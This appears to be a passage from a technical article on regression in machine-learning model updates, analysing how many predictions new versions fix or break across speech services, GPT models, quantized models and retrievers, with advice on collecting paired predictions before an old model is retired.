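The published figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. With ten possible digits, the bounds on the broken share are 0 and about 8.7%. At the lower bound, the update would have fixed 66 of the 2,000 recordings, broken none, and replaced one wrong answer with another in 346. At the upper bound, it would have fixed 239, broken 173, and replaced no wrong answers with other wrong ones. Both cases give 412 changed predictions and a net gain of 66 correct ones.

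The lower end, an update that broke no cases, is unlikely. Both versions would have got the same 440 recordings wrong but given the same wrong answer for only 94 of them, or 21%, well below the 42% and 60% that Kim and colleagues found for mostly unrelated language models. The comparison between language models and speech recognisers is loose, though, and speech services can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice test allows, because they can return nothing at all.

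On the same recordings, the accuracy of Google's service went from 30.1% in 2020 to 54.3% in 2021 and 52.8% in 2022, with an average overlap of 82.1%. Across the three pairs of years, the changed shares add up to 53.7%, and changes in accuracy account for 48.4 points of that. The update between 2020 and 2021 can have broken at most half of the remaining 5.3 points, or about 2.7% of the recordings, while accuracy rose by 24 points. Chen, Cai and colleagues explain that it broke so few because many of the newly correct recordings had previously produced an empty result, and an update cannot lose a correct answer where the old version returned nothing.

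IBM's accuracy fell back to 74.1% in 2022, so the later changes broke the predictions for at least 78 recordings, or 3.9%. At least 16% of the predictions differed between 2020 and 2022, but accuracy was only 0.6 points lower, so someone who had tested the service only in those two years might have concluded that little had happened. The 16% is derived from the average overlap of 75.6%, which means that the three shares of changed predictions add up to 73.2%. Subtracting the 20.6% for 2020–2021 leaves 52.6% for the other two comparisons. A prediction that is the same in 2020 and 2022 but different in 2021 must also have changed between 2020 and 2021, so the share for 2021–2022 can exceed the share for 2020–2022 by at most 20.6 points. The share for 2020–2022 is therefore at least (52.6 − 20.6) / 2, or 16%.

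The reversal was larger on AMNIST, where IBM's accuracy fell from 98.3% to 91.2% in the 2021 test and then rose to 98.5%. After the first change, the service got at least 7.1% of the 30,000 recordings wrong that it had previously gotten right, which is more than 2,100 recordings. A customer who skipped the 2021 test would have missed the drop.

Chen and colleagues released the individual predictions, so anyone can replace these bounds with exact counts. According to the data instructions, reproduced in the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, the predictions and correct labels are in separate files that use the same ID for each example. Matching the IDs across two dates would sort all 2,000 DIGIT recordings into the five outcomes, a count the HAPI paper does not report. Users can also browse the records in *HAPI Explorer*, a companion tool.

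### GPT-4 on medical exam questions

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) applied the method to language models. They compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, then the models behind ChatGPT, on several tasks, including questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4's accuracy on the exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, and 12.2% of its answers changed. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 27.9% of its answers changed. Because the share of changed answers was larger than the drop in accuracy, they concluded that the June versions corrected earlier errors and made new ones.

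The second half of that conclusion is certain for GPT-4, since accuracy can't fall by 4.2 points unless at least 4.2% of the answers went from right to wrong. The first half doesn't strictly follow, because the June version may have corrected nothing. The broken share is between 4.2% and 8.2%, and the fixed share is always 4.2 points smaller, so it is between 0 and 4.0%. If the fixed share is 0, the June version broke 4.2% of the questions and gave a different wrong answer on another 8.0%, which together make up the 12.2% of answers that changed.

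That would require the two versions to have agreed on only 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues found slightly more agreement than that between mostly unrelated models, so the June version very likely corrected some answers. The figures for GPT-3.5 allow an even wider range, with a broken share of up to 14.4%.

Another task in the same paper supports the conclusion better. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked 500 questions about how many happy numbers lie in a given interval. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, as the June version stopped working through the steps, and 67.6% of its answers changed. Only 32.4% of the answers stayed the same, so at least 83.6 − 32.4 = 51.2% of the questions went from right to wrong. Accuracy fell by only 48.4 points, so at least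 51.2 − 48.4 = 2.8% of the questions, or 14, must have gone from wrong to right.

GPT-3.5's accuracy instead rose from 30.6% to 48.2%, and 77.2% of its answers changed. By the same argument, at least 39 questions (7.8%) went from right to wrong in the June version, even though accuracy rose by 17.6 points overall. Neither result requires assuming how often the two versions gave the same wrong answer.

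None of these calculations separates the effect of the update from chance. A language model can give different answers to the same question. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice on a set of opinion questions, 2.8% of answers differed between runs for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Variation of that size on the medical exam would account for a substantial part of GPT-4's 12.2%.

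### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Some later studies compared the answers question by question, so their counts don't depend on bounds. *Assessing ChatGPT-v4 for Guideline-Concordant Inflammatory Bowel Disease* (2025) put the same 51 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT-4 at the start of the study, after 15 days and after 180 days. It answered 46, 47 and 43 correctly. Between day 15 and day 180, seven answers went from right to wrong and three from wrong to right, which gives the net loss of four. A doctor who had noted the 47 questions it got right on day 15 would have been misled on seven of them, or 15%, half a year later. (The counts for the first two weeks, four fixed and two broken, don't match the reported gain of one question, so one of the figures must be wrong.)

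Fifty-one questions are too few for a precise rate, and repeated tests through a chat window have other weaknesses. *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, a similar study using practice papers for the UK medical licensing exam, lists two. The researchers asked each question only once per test, so they couldn't measure how much the answers vary when the model hasn't changed. They also left web browsing on, and the practice papers are freely available online, so the model may have looked up the answers.

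Xu and Wu's study of OpenAI's models has larger numbers. It differs from HAPI in that customers chose between GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by name, whereas the services in HAPI changed while keeping the same name. Xu and Wu published results from 50 runs per question, as well as what a customer would have found by asking each question once.

| Update | Test | Questions | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
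| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | graduate-level knowledge | 500 | 27 | 20 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | olympiad mathematics | 100 | 14 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | instruction following | 300 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | graduate-level knowledge | 500 | 28 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | olympiad mathematics | 100 | 6 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | instruction following | 300 | 25 | 47 |

Over the two updates, 142 answers went from wrong to right and 119 from right to wrong. On the knowledge test, the broken share was about 4% both times, within the 2020 to 2022 range in the table for Amazon's sentiment service. This match is partly luck, since Xu and Wu left out tests that were too easy for the models, and single runs include ordinary variation. But in repeated runs, they also found reliable changes in 12% to 24% of the questions, depending on the test and the pair of models. Cacioli found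 similar rates in small open models, with reliable changes in 21% of the questions between two versions of Llama and 28% between two generations of Qwen, a Chinese model family.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 language-model services from 10 providers for more than four months to see how often they changed without a new name. Every hour, they sent each service a single letter and recorded the probabilities that the model gave to the possible first pieces of its reply. These probabilities fluctuate a little between requests, so the researchers looked for lasting shifts in the averages. At six of the providers, they detected 36 changes in about 31 years of combined monitoring, or slightly more than one per service per year. The rate ranged from 0.8 a year at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. A detected change may come from a new model,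 new software or new hardware, and the method is sensitive enough to register changes that would hardly ever alter an answer. The results therefore show how often a customer has reason to repeat a test, but they do not estimate how many cases broke.

Chatbots with web access can drift even faster. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) collected scores from several chatbots for the same items day after day. For every model, scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. For the presidential actions, the extra difference was 0.08 to 0.20 points. After 25 days, the average difference for four of the model settings had reached 0.46 to 0.62 points, still less than the 0.67 to 0.88 points that separated them from other models on a single day. Model updates may have caused the drift, but so may the news,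 which the chatbots could look up. The scores are judgments with no agreed right answer, so nobody can classify the changes as fixes or new errors.

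## Why two versions of a model disagree

Repeated tests of a commercial service show that its predictions changed but not why, because providers rarely disclose what they altered. Researchers who train or modify models can change one thing at a time and count the cases that each change breaks. Some predictions change even when the researchers change only the random numbers used in training.

### Training randomness

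A neural network computes a score for each label from an input and predicts the label with the highest score. The scores depend on millions of numbers called *weights*. Training starts with random weights and goes through example inputs in random order, adjusting the weights to reduce errors. Two training runs with different random numbers therefore end with different weights and slightly different scores.

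A small difference in scores can change a prediction when the *margin*, the gap between the highest score and the second highest, is also small. Suppose a network gives a photo a score of 0.41 for "husky" and 0.39 for "wolf". If a second training run shifts 0.02 from "husky" to "wolf", the scores become 0.39 and 0.41 and the prediction changes. The photo is now a broken case if it shows a husky, a fixed case if it shows a wolf, and a changed error if it shows anything else. The same shift would not change the prediction for a photo with scores of 0.90 and 0.05.

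Training reduces the average error, but many different sets of weights reach nearly the same average while making errors on different inputs. Yan and colleagues use this to explain why their two ResNet-152 networks disagreed on 10.4% of the images despite being equally accurate. Because their accuracy was equal, the broken rate was at most half of that, or 5.2%.

In one experiment, researchers trained 16 copies of a ResNet-18 network from different random weights and averaged their scores, which cancels out much of the random variation. They then built a second averaged group from 16 new copies. Replacing the first group with the second turned 1.7% of cases from right to wrong, compared with 6.44% when one single network replaced another. Averaging reduced the error rate proportionally much less, from about 30% to 26%, so most of the drop in newly wrong cases came from removing randomness.

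Far simpler models have the same problem. Srivastava and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person, to predict credit risk. They trained 25 pairs of models on identical data, and average accuracy was 70.5% for both members of a pair. On average, the second model still got 5.5% of the cases wrong that the first had got right. (That is 3.9% of all cases, but another score in the same paper implies 6.4%, so the exact rate is uncertain.)

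A single retraining breaks only a few percent of the predictions, but which ones it breaks varies from one pair of models to the next. As the researchers compared more pairs, the number of people whose correct prediction became wrong at least once rose steeply and then levelled off at about 800, or 40.5% of the test set.

### Predictive multiplicity

*Predictive multiplicity* means that models with nearly equal accuracy give conflicting predictions for the same individual. Researchers call the collection of such models the *Rashomon set*, after a film in which witnesses give contradictory accounts of one event. Watson-Daniels and colleagues define it relative to a baseline model $h_0$. If $M(h)$ is the error of a model $h$ and $\epsilon$ is the extra error someone is willing to tolerate, the set is

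$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon(h_0) = \{h : M(h) \le M(h_0) + \epsilon\}.$$

The *ambiguity* of the set is the share of cases on which at least two of its models disagree. Researchers can't list every model in the set, so they train several with different random seeds and keep those that are accurate enough.

Two versions of a model can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many cases. In an example from Cormier and colleagues, two classifiers with 90% and 91% accuracy could differ on up to 19% of cases.

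Watson-Daniels and colleagues therefore tested whether the cases on which near-equal models disagree are also the ones whose predictions change in a later update. They used three datasets, on income, credit and mortgages. For the small update, they trained the old version on 95% of the data and the new one on all of it. For the large update, they trained the old version on only half the data. The table gives their results for an ordinary neural network, where "flagged" cases are those on which the near-equal models disagreed.

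| Dataset | Cases flagged | Changed by small update | Of these, flagged | Changed by large update | Of these, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 4.7% | 2.8% | 73% | 5.8% | 58% |
| Credit | 5.3% | 2.9% | 85% | 5.0% | 47% |
| Mortgages | 2.1% | 0.7% | 78% | 4.2% | 68% |

For small updates, the forecast is good. The flagged cases made up only 2% to 5% of each test set but included 73% to 85% of the predictions that changed. False alarms were common, though. On the income data, the flagged cases that changed were about 2.0% of the test set, so more than half of the flags were unnecessary. After large updates, the flags caught only about half to two thirds of the changes. (The mortgage figures for the large update don't quite fit together, since 68% of 4.2% is more than the 2.1% flagged. The published values are averages over several runs.)

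Both updates added data from the same source and kept the same kind of network. If a provider also changes the network's design, such a test will probably miss more changes. The flags also can't show whether a prediction will change for better or worse. A developer can't avoid the problem by deploying a different model from the set, either. Watson-Daniels and colleagues prove that models that differ only in their random numbers all have the same expected number of changes at the next update.

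*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends that providers of high-risk AI systems search for other models of similar accuracy and tell the organisations that deploy the system where the models' predictions conflict. The results above suggest that this information would also identify many of the predictions that a minor retraining will change.

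### Larger networks, more data and inherited weights

Most real updates are meant to improve the model, for example by using a larger network or more training data. Yan and colleagues measured what such updates break when developers take no special steps to preserve the old answers. All the updates in the table use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The fixed shares can be calculated from the other columns. The last column is the relative rate, which would be 100% if the old and new models' errors were independent.

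| Update | Old error | New error | Fixed | Broken | Relative to independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 trained again | 30.24% | 30.29% | 6.39% | 6.44% | 30.5% |
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-50 | 30.24% | 25.85% | 9.28% | 4.89% | 27.1% |
| ResNet-18 to DenseNet-161 | 30.24% | 22.86% | 11.41% | 4.03% | 25.3% |
| Twice as many images per label | 28.58% | 23.65% | 8.91% | 3.98% | 23.6% |
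| The same, starting from the old weights | 28.58% | 24.92% | 6.94% | 3.28% | 18.4% |
| Larger network and twice the images | 35.34% | 23.81% | 15.09% | 3.56% | 23.1% |
| Twice as many labels | 19.30% | 23.65% | 3.70% | 8.05% | 42.2% |

(The last column is recalculated from the others, because the paper prints 19.5% for the update with twice as many images, which doesn't match the rest of its row.)

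Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 introduced about one new error for every two it corrected. New errors affected 4.89% of images, compared with 6.44% when ResNet-18 was simply retrained, but mostly because the larger network made fewer errors overall. As a share of the rate expected if the old and new networks' errors were independent, new errors fell only from 30.5% to 27.1%. The larger network is also newly trained, and its errors resemble the old network's only slightly more than a retrained copy's do.

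A new version keeps more of the old behaviour if its training continues from the old weights. When Yan and colleagues doubled the training images, continuing from the old weights reduced the broken share from 3.98% to 3.28%, but the new network was 1.3 points less accurate than one trained from scratch. Starting both versions from the same third network had no clear benefit. The researchers made two versions by training the same ImageNet weights further on photos of plants and animals. The second version broke 7.77% of the cases. That is 31.9% of what independent errors would break, about the same proportion as for networks trained from scratch on ImageNet.

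Adding labels can also make two versions disagree, as the last row of the table shows. The old network could assign 500 labels and the new one 1,000, but the test contained only images from the original 500. Each new label was therefore another possible wrong answer, and the update broke more than twice as many cases as it fixed. A provider that adds categories to a service can make it worse for customers who need only the old ones.

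### Errors in the new training data

New training data often contain more mistakes than the old data. For example, a team may check its first few thousand labels by hand and later add a much larger set from the web. Srivastava and colleagues simulated this by training one model on a small clean dataset and a second on a larger dataset with deliberate mistakes in particular categories. They started the second model from the first model's weights because this consistently improved accuracy and compatibility.

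Researchers swapped some labels between handwritten zeros and sixes in one experiment, and between photos of cars and trucks in another. With 30% of these labels wrong, the new model was still more accurate than the old one, both overall and on the affected categories, but a noticeably larger share of its errors were ones the old model had not made. Above 40%, accuracy on the affected categories began to fall while overall accuracy still rose. As the researchers added more wrong labels, the broken cases became more concentrated in the affected categories. Because the researchers chose where to put the wrong labels, this is direct evidence that those labels caused the broken cases.

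Mislabelled images can also break predictions in categories other than the one they were assigned to. In a version of the task that had no category for zero, labelling images of zeros as sixes increased the number of broken cases for twos, fives and nines as well as sixes.

Wrong labels can also affect a group that has no label of its own. Srivastava and colleagues reversed the ratings of some film reviews that contained the word "comedy". When 40% to 47% of the comedy ratings were wrong, the new model was more accurate on both positive and negative reviews, but less accurate on comedies. Comparing accuracy label by label, as the survey of commercial services recommended, would have missed the loss. Listing the broken cases would have revealed it, since 59.5% of them were comedies when 47% of the comedy ratings were wrong, compared with 20% when none were. The test had only 400 reviews, so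 these percentages are imprecise.

The researchers also traced the consequences for a system that catches fraudulent receipts using a character reader and a list of fake company names such as "G00gle", with zeros in place of the letter o. They swapped a quarter of the training labels between "o" and "0" and between "i" and "l". The update raised the reader's overall accuracy from 64% to 77%, but its accuracy on the digit zero fell from 89% to 10%. Accuracy on the capital Z, which nobody had mislabelled, also fell, from 79% to 21%. The estimated chance of misreading at least one character in "G00gle" rose from 85% to 99%. About 7% of all characters were broken cases, including those the fraud list relied on.

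### Compression

A compressed copy of a model shows the effect of near-ties more clearly because it is usually not retrained. The most common compression method, *quantization*, rounds each weight to, for example, 4 or 8 bits instead of 16. Without retraining, any changed answer must come from the rounding, apart from the small variation between runs of any model, which *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) measures separately.

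Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization methods on chat models from the Llama 2 and Yi families. Accuracy usually stayed within 2 points of the original, but five of the six methods often changed at least 5% of the answers from right to wrong or wrong to right. The largest change was 13.6%.

If answers had changed at random, accuracy would probably have fallen further. A model that is usually right has more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. And on a question with four options, any change to a right answer makes it wrong, but a random change to a wrong answer corrects it only one time in three.

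Dutta and colleagues attribute the small loss in accuracy to margins, which tend to be smaller when a model's answer is wrong. On MMLU, the largest Llama 2 model had an average margin of 0.758 on questions it got right and 0.434 on those it got wrong. Rounding therefore changes a larger share of wrong answers than right ones. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of that model's right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

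At these rates, the copy of a model that gets 60% of the questions right would break 3.0% of all answers and change another 5.3% that were already wrong. If a third of those wrong answers became right, the copy would fix 1.8% of all answers and accuracy would fall by 1.2 points. Dutta and colleagues observed that the true share is usually above a third, because the right option is often the model's second choice. If it were half, accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. Their account explains why the loss is small, but it doesn't imply that gains and losses must cancel exactly.

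*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) examines reward models, which score other language models' answers so that developers can pick the better of two. One model, compressed by rounding, chose the right answer in 88.38% of 2,985 pairs, compared with 88.41% for the original. Yet 119 decisions had changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. The rounding changed about 2% of the right decisions and 17% of the wrong ones, as the margin account would predict. Such a close balance was unusual. Broken decisions outnumbered fixed ones in all 24 combinations of model and compression method listed in the paper, by as little as 18 to 15 in the most accurate model and as much as 265 to 101 in the smallest.

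They also give a formula for the chance that a decision changes:

$$P(\text{change}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the original margin, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the shifts that rounding causes in the margin, and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. An exact tie changes half the time, a decision with a margin of one $\sigma$ changes 16% of the time, and one with a margin of two $\sigma$ changes about 2% of the time. In the reward models, at least 89% of the decisions that changed had margins below two $\sigma$. In the Qwen3 family, the share of all decisions with margins below two $\sigma$ fell from 24.9% for the smallest model to 7.0% for the largest, which explains why compression changed more decisions in small models.

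The formula predicts where changes occur better than how many occur. It overestimated the number of changes in all 30 combinations of reward model and method, and underestimated it for some chat models used as judges. For one of these judges, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did.

Rounding seems to affect margins much as random noise does. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared 802 altered copies of 19 models with their originals and counted how often the most likely next piece of text changed. The alterations narrowed the margin about as often as they widened it when the choice was close. Only narrowing the margin can change the choice, so the number of changes depends on the size of the shifts and on how many choices are near a tie. Copies with random noise added to their weights followed nearly the same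 pattern as compressed ones.

Models have many near-ties on tasks they do poorly, so a test on familiar material can be misleading. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small model that chooses between named options. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its decisions on data like its training data and 21.4% on questions from public tests, where it did little better than chance. A small language model in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) was similarly unstable. Its accuracy was 49.5% when compressed to 8 bits and 49.8% at about 6 bits, but 15.8% of the answers differed between the two copies.

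Compression can involve randomness of its own. Some methods run the model on a sample of text to adjust the rounding. Singh compared two such methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and test, using five samples from the same collection of text. In five of the eight combinations, changing only the sample changed which method was more accurate. For one model on school mathematics problems, the two methods' average accuracies differed by 0.58 points, but switching from GPTQ to AWQ broke 9.1% of the answers and fixed 8.5%.

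### Changes around the model

Users can also get different answers when the model stays the same. Many language-model services search a document collection and give the model the best passages along with the question. If someone replaces the search program, called a *retriever*, the model may no longer receive the passage needed to answer the question.

Irankhah and Arif (2026) measured how often this happens in *RAGFlip*. They replaced BM25, an older program that looks for passages containing the question's words, with three neural retrievers, which can also find passages that use different words. They counted a search as successful if at least one relevant passage appeared among the top results.

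Every retriever that replaced BM25 was better overall, but each also failed on some searches where BM25 had succeeded. With ten passages per question, a retriever called E5 raised the number of successful searches from 1,600 to 2,959 out of 3,452 general-knowledge questions. It fixed 1,422 searches and broke 63, or 3.9% of BM25's successes. On 648 finance questions, a retriever called BGE fixed 184 searches and broke 28, or 9.2% of BM25's successes. When the model received only the top passage, the replacements lost between 8.6% and 37.5% of BM25's successes, depending on the retriever and the collection.

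When a question needs more than one passage, the broken rate depends heavily on how success is defined. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, the three retrievers lost 1.9% to 2.4% of the old successes when finding one relevant passage counted as success, and 12.3% to 17.3% when the search had to find all the relevant passages.

To check that the new type of retriever was responsible, Irankhah and Arif made small changes to BM25's own settings. On the general-knowledge questions, these changes broke 20 to 23 of the 1,600 successes, while the neural retrievers broke 63 to 97. They then gave an unchanged language model the passages found for some of the HotpotQA questions. Some of the broken searches turned a correct answer into a wrong one, but others did not, since a model may be able to answer from its training or from another passage. Updates to the software around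 a language model can therefore break answers even for a customer who keeps using the same version of the model.

### Whether broken cases are just hard cases

If near-ties cause most of the changes, the broken cases should be ones that the old version was unsure about. Evidence from simple classifiers partly supports this. In Srivastava and colleagues' credit-risk models, broken cases clustered near a confidence of 50%, but one of the two models was highly confident about some of them. Yan and colleagues found that predictions on broken images were more uncertain than average, but not enough to separate those images clearly from the rest.

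Broken cases are better described as borderline than hard, because the old version got them right. Srivastava and colleagues counted how often a model learned a case during training and then got it wrong again. For one set of models, this happened an average of 1.5 times for broken cases, 0.8 times for cases that both versions got wrong by the end of training, and 0.5 times for cases that both got right.

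Sheng and Lu tested the idea on five language model updates, each within one model family, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights and always chose the most likely next piece of text, so the same question always produced the same answer. They took the questions the old version had answered correctly and ranked them by its confidence, measured as the probability of the chosen option for multiple-choice questions and as the average log-probability of the pieces of text in the answer for mathematics and code.

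They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen broken case had lower confidence than a randomly chosen case that stayed right. A value of 1 would mean that confidence separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 would mean that it does no better than chance.

| Test | Task | Range over five updates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | multiple choice | 0.74–0.84 | 0.78 |
| GPQA | multiple choice | 0.65–0.75 | 0.71 |
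| GSM8K | mathematics | 0.54–0.68 | 0.60 |
| MATH | mathematics | 0.55–0.70 | 0.61 |
| HumanEval | code | 0.44–0.64 | 0.53 |
| MBPP | code | 0.48–0.70 | 0.63 |

Low confidence is a useful warning on multiple-choice questions and a weak one on mathematics. Sheng and Lu conclude that it is weakest on code, but their conclusion rests on HumanEval, where each update broke only 10 to 17 answers. On MBPP, the other code test, the average was slightly higher than on mathematics.

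The difference between tasks probably comes from the length of the answers. A multiple-choice answer is a single decision with a single margin. A program or a worked solution consists of hundreds of small decisions, and one changed step can ruin it even if the model was confident on average. Sheng and Lu offer a similar hypothesis for why confidence is less useful on longer answers.

After a very large update, the old model's low confidence can even be a misleading warning. Sheng and Lu analysed the update from Llama 2 to Llama 3 separately because the new model was so much stronger, and the value on MMLU-Pro was 0.30. Among the questions that Llama 2 had answered correctly, it had usually been more confident about the ones that Llama 3 got wrong. Llama 2 had relatively few correct answers, so the estimate is imprecise, but someone who rechecked only its least confident answers would have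 missed most of the ones that the update broke.

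## Collecting paired predictions from a changing service

The old version's confidence is a poor guide to which answers an update will break, so a customer has to run both versions on the same inputs. OpenAI similarly advises customers whose model is about to shut down to run representative requests on the old model and its replacement before switching. The comparison is simple, but careless data collection can make an update appear to break answers it didn't, or hide real breaks.

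### Choosing the cases

Most of the cases should be a random sample of what the customer's own users send, because otherwise the broken share won't apply to the customer's traffic. A file of past complaints contains mostly cases that the old version got wrong, which an update can fix but cannot break, so it can make an update look better than it is. A set of examples that the old version handled well leaves little for an update to fix, so updates will tend to look harmful.

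A random sample will contain few rare cases, even if mistakes on them are serious. A fraud team might therefore add receipts with fake names such as "G00gle", and a hospital might add patients without laboratory results. These added cases need to be counted separately. Suppose a customer adds 100 payroll emails to a random sample of 1,000 emails, and the update breaks predictions for 20 of the payroll emails and 60 of the random sample. The broken share of ordinary traffic is still 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. Combining the two groups would give 80 out of 1,100, or 7.3%, because payroll emails would be overrepresented.

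### Running both versions

Before sending the first request, the customer should decide on the inputs, prompt, settings and marking rules and hold them constant, so that only the model version differs. If the model receives passages from a document search, both versions should get the same saved passages. Web search should be off, because answers can otherwise change with the news.

Providers no longer let customers control every setting. One such setting is *temperature*, which controls how much chance enters into a language model's choice of words. Chen, Zaharia and Zou set it to 0.1 in their 2023 comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to make the answers less random. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, doesn't accept a custom temperature. It also doesn't return log probabilities, which many customers use as a confidence score. Google deprecated the temperature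 setting in July 2026. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists it as removed from the October 2026 version of the company's interface, which rejects any request that includes it. If the new version of a model doesn't accept an old setting, the customer can test each version with the settings they would use in practice, but the different settings may then cause some of the changed answers.

For each case and each version, the customer should save the following:

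| Record | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Case number | matching the two versions' answers |
| Raw output, unedited | marking the answers again under a different rule |
| Extracted answer | calculating overlap and counting the five outcomes |
| Confidence score, if there is one | finding changes that leave the label the same |
| Date and time | linking a change to a provider's announcement |
| Version name in the request, and in the reply if the service returns one | noticing that a different model answered |

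The two versions should answer each case within minutes of each other. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but the company can change the software around the model, such as the safety classifiers and the program that routes requests. These changes occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. If the old version ran in March and the new one in June, these differences would look like effects of the update. Each version's answers can still vary between runs, and measuring that variation takes repeated runs.

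The customer should then match the outputs by case number, not by their position in the file. One missing row would pair every later answer with the wrong case and produce many false changes.

The customer can repeat a request that failed because of a network error, but should keep refusals, empty replies and replies cut off before the answer in the results, because users will get those too. If the old version answered correctly and the new one refuses, the case counts as broken by the update. Leaving out refusals can remove most of a test. In Chen, Zaharia and Zou's study, GPT-4 gave an opinion on 97.6% of survey questions in March 2023 but on only 22.1% in June.

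### Which model a name refers to

A *pinned version* is a model version that the provider promises not to alter while it is on offer. Other names are pointers, which the provider can redirect to a newer model at any time. A date in the name used to be a good sign of a pinned version, but some providers now pin names without dates. These examples come from the documentation of three providers in late 2026:

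| Name in the request | Provider | Model that answers |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-opus-4-6` | Anthropic | one fixed model, although the name has no date |
| `claude-opus-4-5` | Anthropic | the most recent dated release of Claude Opus 4.5 |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Google | the newest Flash model; Google changed it in January and May 2026 |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash until October 8, 2026, and Gemini 3.8 Flash since then |
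| `chat-latest` | OpenAI | the latest model in ChatGPT; OpenAI changed it in June, August and October 2026 |

Google began redirecting requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` eight weeks after releasing the model, even though this was a "stable" name. Google advises most customers to use a specific stable model in finished products, and says that such models "usually don't change". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a republished copy of Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1, 2026. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15.

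Redirection can also invalidate a comparison. A customer who tested `gemini-3.7-flash` against `gemini-3.8-flash` after October 8 would have compared the newer model with itself. Overlap would have been close to 100%, so the update would have seemed harmless.

Other services return an error when a customer requests a retired model. Anthropic does this, and Google typically does so on its separate cloud platform. The error interrupts the customer's software, but it also alerts the customer to the change.

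A service's answers can change even when the model and its name stay the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug that had made both models worse at understanding images. It kept their names and recommended that customers who send images rerun their evaluations. Anyone who had saved image results before the fix needed the date of each request to know which results to replace.

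OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes "snapshots" as a way to lock in one version of a model and keep its behaviour consistent, but the only snapshot it lists for that model is the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. A customer can't tell from the name alone whether the model has changed, so it makes sense to run the same small test regularly.

Retirement dates limit the time for a comparison. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it withdrew the model on November 30. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but may give only about two weeks for preview models. These minimums aren't always safe to plan around, since OpenAI's list shows only three months between the notice for GPT-4.1, on October 14, 2026, and its shutdown.

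### After the old version is gone

A customer who saved the old version's outputs can still make a full comparison after the shutdown by running the new version on the same inputs. Saved accuracy figures aren't enough. How much a customer can still find out depends on what is on file:

| Saved with the inputs and correct labels | What a later test of the new version can show |
|---|---|
| Raw outputs | all five outcomes, under any marking rule |
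| Extracted answers | all five outcomes, under the old extraction rule |
| A right-or-wrong mark for each case | fixed and broken cases; with more than two labels, not the overlap or the changed errors |
| The confusion matrix | the net gain for each correct label, and minimum numbers of fixed and broken cases |
| The accuracy | the net gain, and a wide range for the broken cases (0 to 170 in the spam example) |

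Nobody can run the old version after it shuts down. Before then, customers should run it more than once to measure how much its answers vary, and on more inputs than they can label to cover cases they might otherwise think of too late. They can add labels later, and only where the prediction changed. A company that already logs its requests and the replies may have most of these data.

### How marking rules create false broken cases

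A marking rule extracts the answer from the output and compares it with the correct one. If an update changes how the model writes its answers, the rule can count a case as broken even though the new answer is as good as the old one.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 50 easy programming problems from LeetCode, a website that automatically runs and judges submitted programs. They told the models to reply with code only and submitted each reply unedited. LeetCode accepted 52% of GPT-4's replies in March 2023 but only 10% in June. The June version put triple quotes around its code. These marks format code in a chat window but aren't valid Python in that position, so the programs didn't run. When the researchers removed everything except the code, GPT-4's pass rate was 52% in March and 70% in June.

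Under strict marking, the number of correct unedited replies fell from 26 to 5, so at least 21 cases counted as broken. With the extra text removed, only 15 of the June programs failed. At least 6 of the 21 were therefore false broken cases, in which the new program worked, and the true number may be much higher. Removing the extra text changed a net loss of 21 problems into a net gain of nine. For GPT-3.5, accuracy fell from 22% to 2% under strict marking but rose slightly, from 46% to 48%, when the code was cleaned.

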